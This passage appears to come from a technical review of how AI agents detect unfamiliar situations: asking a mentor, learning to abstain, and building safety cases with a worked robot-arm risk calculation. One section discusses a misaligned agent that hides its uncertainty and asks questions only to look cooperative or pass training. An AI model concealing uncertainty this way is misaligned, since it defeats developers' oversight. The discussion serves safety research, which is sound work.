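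In outline, the algorithm follows an ordinary learning method in familiar states and asks the mentor when the current state is too far from everything it has experienced. Each answer then guides the agent in similar states, so it needs to ask less often.

This depends on an assumption called *local generalization*, which says that what the agent learns in one state is useful in similar states but becomes less reliable as the states become less similar. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably indicates about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped between those sizes, size alone would be the wrong measure of similarity, and a better measure would have to place the two X-rays far apart.

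The theorem also requires that the problem be simple enough to learn, in the sense of having a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which is the counterpart of VC dimension for learning from examples that arrive one at a time. A more important requirement in practice, and a demanding one, is that the algorithm measure the distance between states perfectly. In CoinRun, for example, if the agent's features leave out the coin, two states that call for opposite actions can be almost zero distance apart, and the agent won't ask for help.

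The guarantee is also only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so an agent that learns from someone who breaks vases may break them too. Plaut doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use, but he takes the theorem as support for a general strategy of mostly following a standard method and asking for help in unfamiliar states.

### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied what an agent can do without a mentor. Their agent has a fixed policy from earlier training. At each step it either commits (follows that policy) or abstains (uses a safe fallback with a reward of 0). Committing can earn a positive reward or a very large negative one, and the agent learns which only if it commits.

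The agent knows how far each state is from its training, represented as a distance from a central point. It also knows that committing at that point gives a positive reward, and that rewards don't change too abruptly with distance. In mathematical terms, the reward *r* is *Lipschitz continuous*, so for some number *L* and all states *x* and *y*,

| *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) | ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *y*‖.

Suppose the reward at the centre is 1 and *L* is 2. At a distance of 0.5, the reward can't be below 0, so committing is safe. At a distance of 3 it could be as low as −5, and at a distance of 100 as low as −199.

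The algorithm divides the states into small regions and tries committing in those near the centre, giving up on a region once it has enough evidence that committing there does harm. In regions far from the centre, it always abstains, even though committing might have been fine in some of them. The longer the agent will operate, the further from the centre it can explore, because the losses from its mistakes are averaged over more steps. Ten mistakes that lose 5 points each add up to 50 points, which is 0.05 per step over 1,000 steps but only 0.00005 over a million.

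Liaw and Plaut prove that the regret per step again falls to zero, this time compared with the best possible choice between committing and abstaining. To do without a mentor, they assume that the states are independent draws from one distribution. The agent's actions then don't affect which states it meets next, so a mistake can be very harmful but can't trap it in Hell. They also assume that a safe fallback always exists. A pilot program that may hand control back before take-off roughly fits these assumptions, but one that is already in the air doesn't, because abstaining now carries its own risk.

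### An agent that hides its uncertainty

All of these methods seem to depend on the agent's cooperation, and a misaligned agent might conceal that it is unsure. Plaut replies that asking for help is part of training a cooperative agent and isn't a way to catch an uncooperative one. He proposes making the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has an incentive to ask.

A small calculation shows how the incentive works and when it disappears. Suppose the coffee robot can save time by pushing past the vase, which is worth 1 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 if the owner does. Going around the vase is worth 0. If the robot assigns probability *p* to the owner minding, pushing past has an expected value of 1 − 11*p*. Asking first reduces the value by *c*, but the robot then pushes past only if the owner doesn't mind, so the expected value is 1 − *p* − *c*.

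At *p* = 0.5, the best choice without asking is to go around, for a value of 0, and asking is worth at most 0.5. At *p* = 0.01, asking is worth at most 0.1, and at *p* = 0.001, at most 0.01. A robot that has become nearly certain therefore has almost no reason to ask, even if it is wrong. A robot with a settled goal that doesn't include what the owner wants gains nothing from the answer at any *p*, though it might still ask now and then to look cooperative.

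The reply therefore succeeds only if training actually makes the agent uncertain about its objective, and the agent stays uncertain in new situations. Developers can't confirm this by watching the agent ask questions during training, because an agent that only wants to pass training would ask them too. The theorems don't address this problem because they assume the agent follows the algorithm.

The objection applies to some detectors more than others. The quitting prompt works only if the model acts on its own uncertainty. A developer can run Deep SVDD on CoinRun's images without the agent's cooperation, though it can still miss a change that looks ordinary. For a system that may be misaligned, an external monitor that can stop the agent is safer than waiting for the agent to ask for help.

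### From an alarm to an acceptable risk

A company that wants to deploy such a system needs a safety case showing that the detector, threshold and response together make it safe enough. The safety case begins with the *operational design domain*, a description of the operating conditions the case covers. For a robot arm, this might specify the size and weight of the boxes and the lighting. Hodge and colleagues point out that some inputs inside this domain can still be unfamiliar to the model, such as a rare European traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The detector therefore has to flag unfamiliar inputs inside the domain as well as inputs from outside it.

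They want designers to set measurable requirements before building the detector, for example a maximum false alarm rate at a given recall, because nobody can test whether a detector is "robust". They also warn against treating "in-distribution" as another word for "safe", so a good AUROC can't establish safety by itself.

According to Haider and colleagues, designers need a convincing account of the kinds of unfamiliar situation that can arise, evidence that the detector recognises them, and reason to believe that the chosen threshold and fallback will then prevent harm. The numbers from their robot arm are enough to work through an example if we add some assumptions about a factory.

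Suppose the factory accepts at most one dangerous drop per 10,000 moves. Let *u* be the share of moves with an unfamiliar box, *h* the chance of a dangerous drop in such a move without a monitor, and *c* the share of those drops that the monitor and fallback prevent. Let *h₀* be the chance of a drop in a familiar move, *a* the share of moves that the monitor stops unnecessarily, and *s* the chance that such a stop itself causes a drop. The total risk per move is approximately

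risk = *u* *h* (1 − *c*) + *h₀* + *a* *s*.

Assume that one move in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar box, with the same mix of changes as in the experiment. Dangerous drops occurred in 198 of 500 such episodes, so without a monitor the factory would have about 4.0 per 10,000 moves. PEDM gave timely alarms for 122 of the 198. If the arm stands still after each alarm, that leaves 1.5 per 10,000, which is over the limit. Even a perfect detector would leave 0.9, because standing still can't prevent 47 of the 198 drops.

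The factory needs separate evidence that the familiar moves are safe. The arm had no dangerous drops in 100 familiar episodes, but a true rate of 3% would still produce that record about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that familiar moves cause at most 0.5 dangerous drops per 10,000, the factory would need about 60,000 moves without one. It could run most of these in simulation, but it would then need to show that the simulator behaves like the real arm.

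Unnecessary stops add 0.1 drops per 10,000 moves if the monitor stops 10% of familiar moves and the arm drops its box in one of every 10,000 such stops. With the 0.5 from familiar moves, that leaves 0.4 for unfamiliar boxes, so the monitor and fallback must prevent at least 90% of the drops those boxes would cause. Standing still prevents 62% with PEDM as the detector and 76% with a perfect detector, so the factory can't meet the requirement by improving the detector alone. It needs a better fallback, such as lowering the box, and has to test that fallback on unfamiliar boxes too.

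The factory could instead have staff check boxes beforehand so that fewer unfamiliar ones arrive. If this reduced their share to one in 4,000, PEDM and standing still would leave about 0.38 drops per 10,000, just within the limit. This assumes that the checks remove all kinds of unfamiliar box equally, whereas scales, for example, would catch the heavy ones but not those that slide.

The least certain part of the calculation is the share of unfamiliar boxes, followed by the assumption that they resemble the five kinds in the test. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that a change is no longer unforeseen once a researcher has put it in a test. The factory therefore has to keep checking its assumptions after the arm starts work. This includes inspecting a sample of moves that raised no alarm, because counting only alarms would miss the unfamiliar boxes that the detector accepts.

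The evidence should also include the detector's speed. The arm's last chance to prevent a drop came 10 to 20 steps beforehand on average, so a detector that takes 15 steps to compute its score would be too slow in many cases, however accurate it was. Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report how long their detectors take, and even fewer report the worst case. If the factory later retrains the arm on the boxes that caused alarms, the inputs the detector scores as familiar will also change, and the factory has to measure the threshold, the timing and the fallback again.
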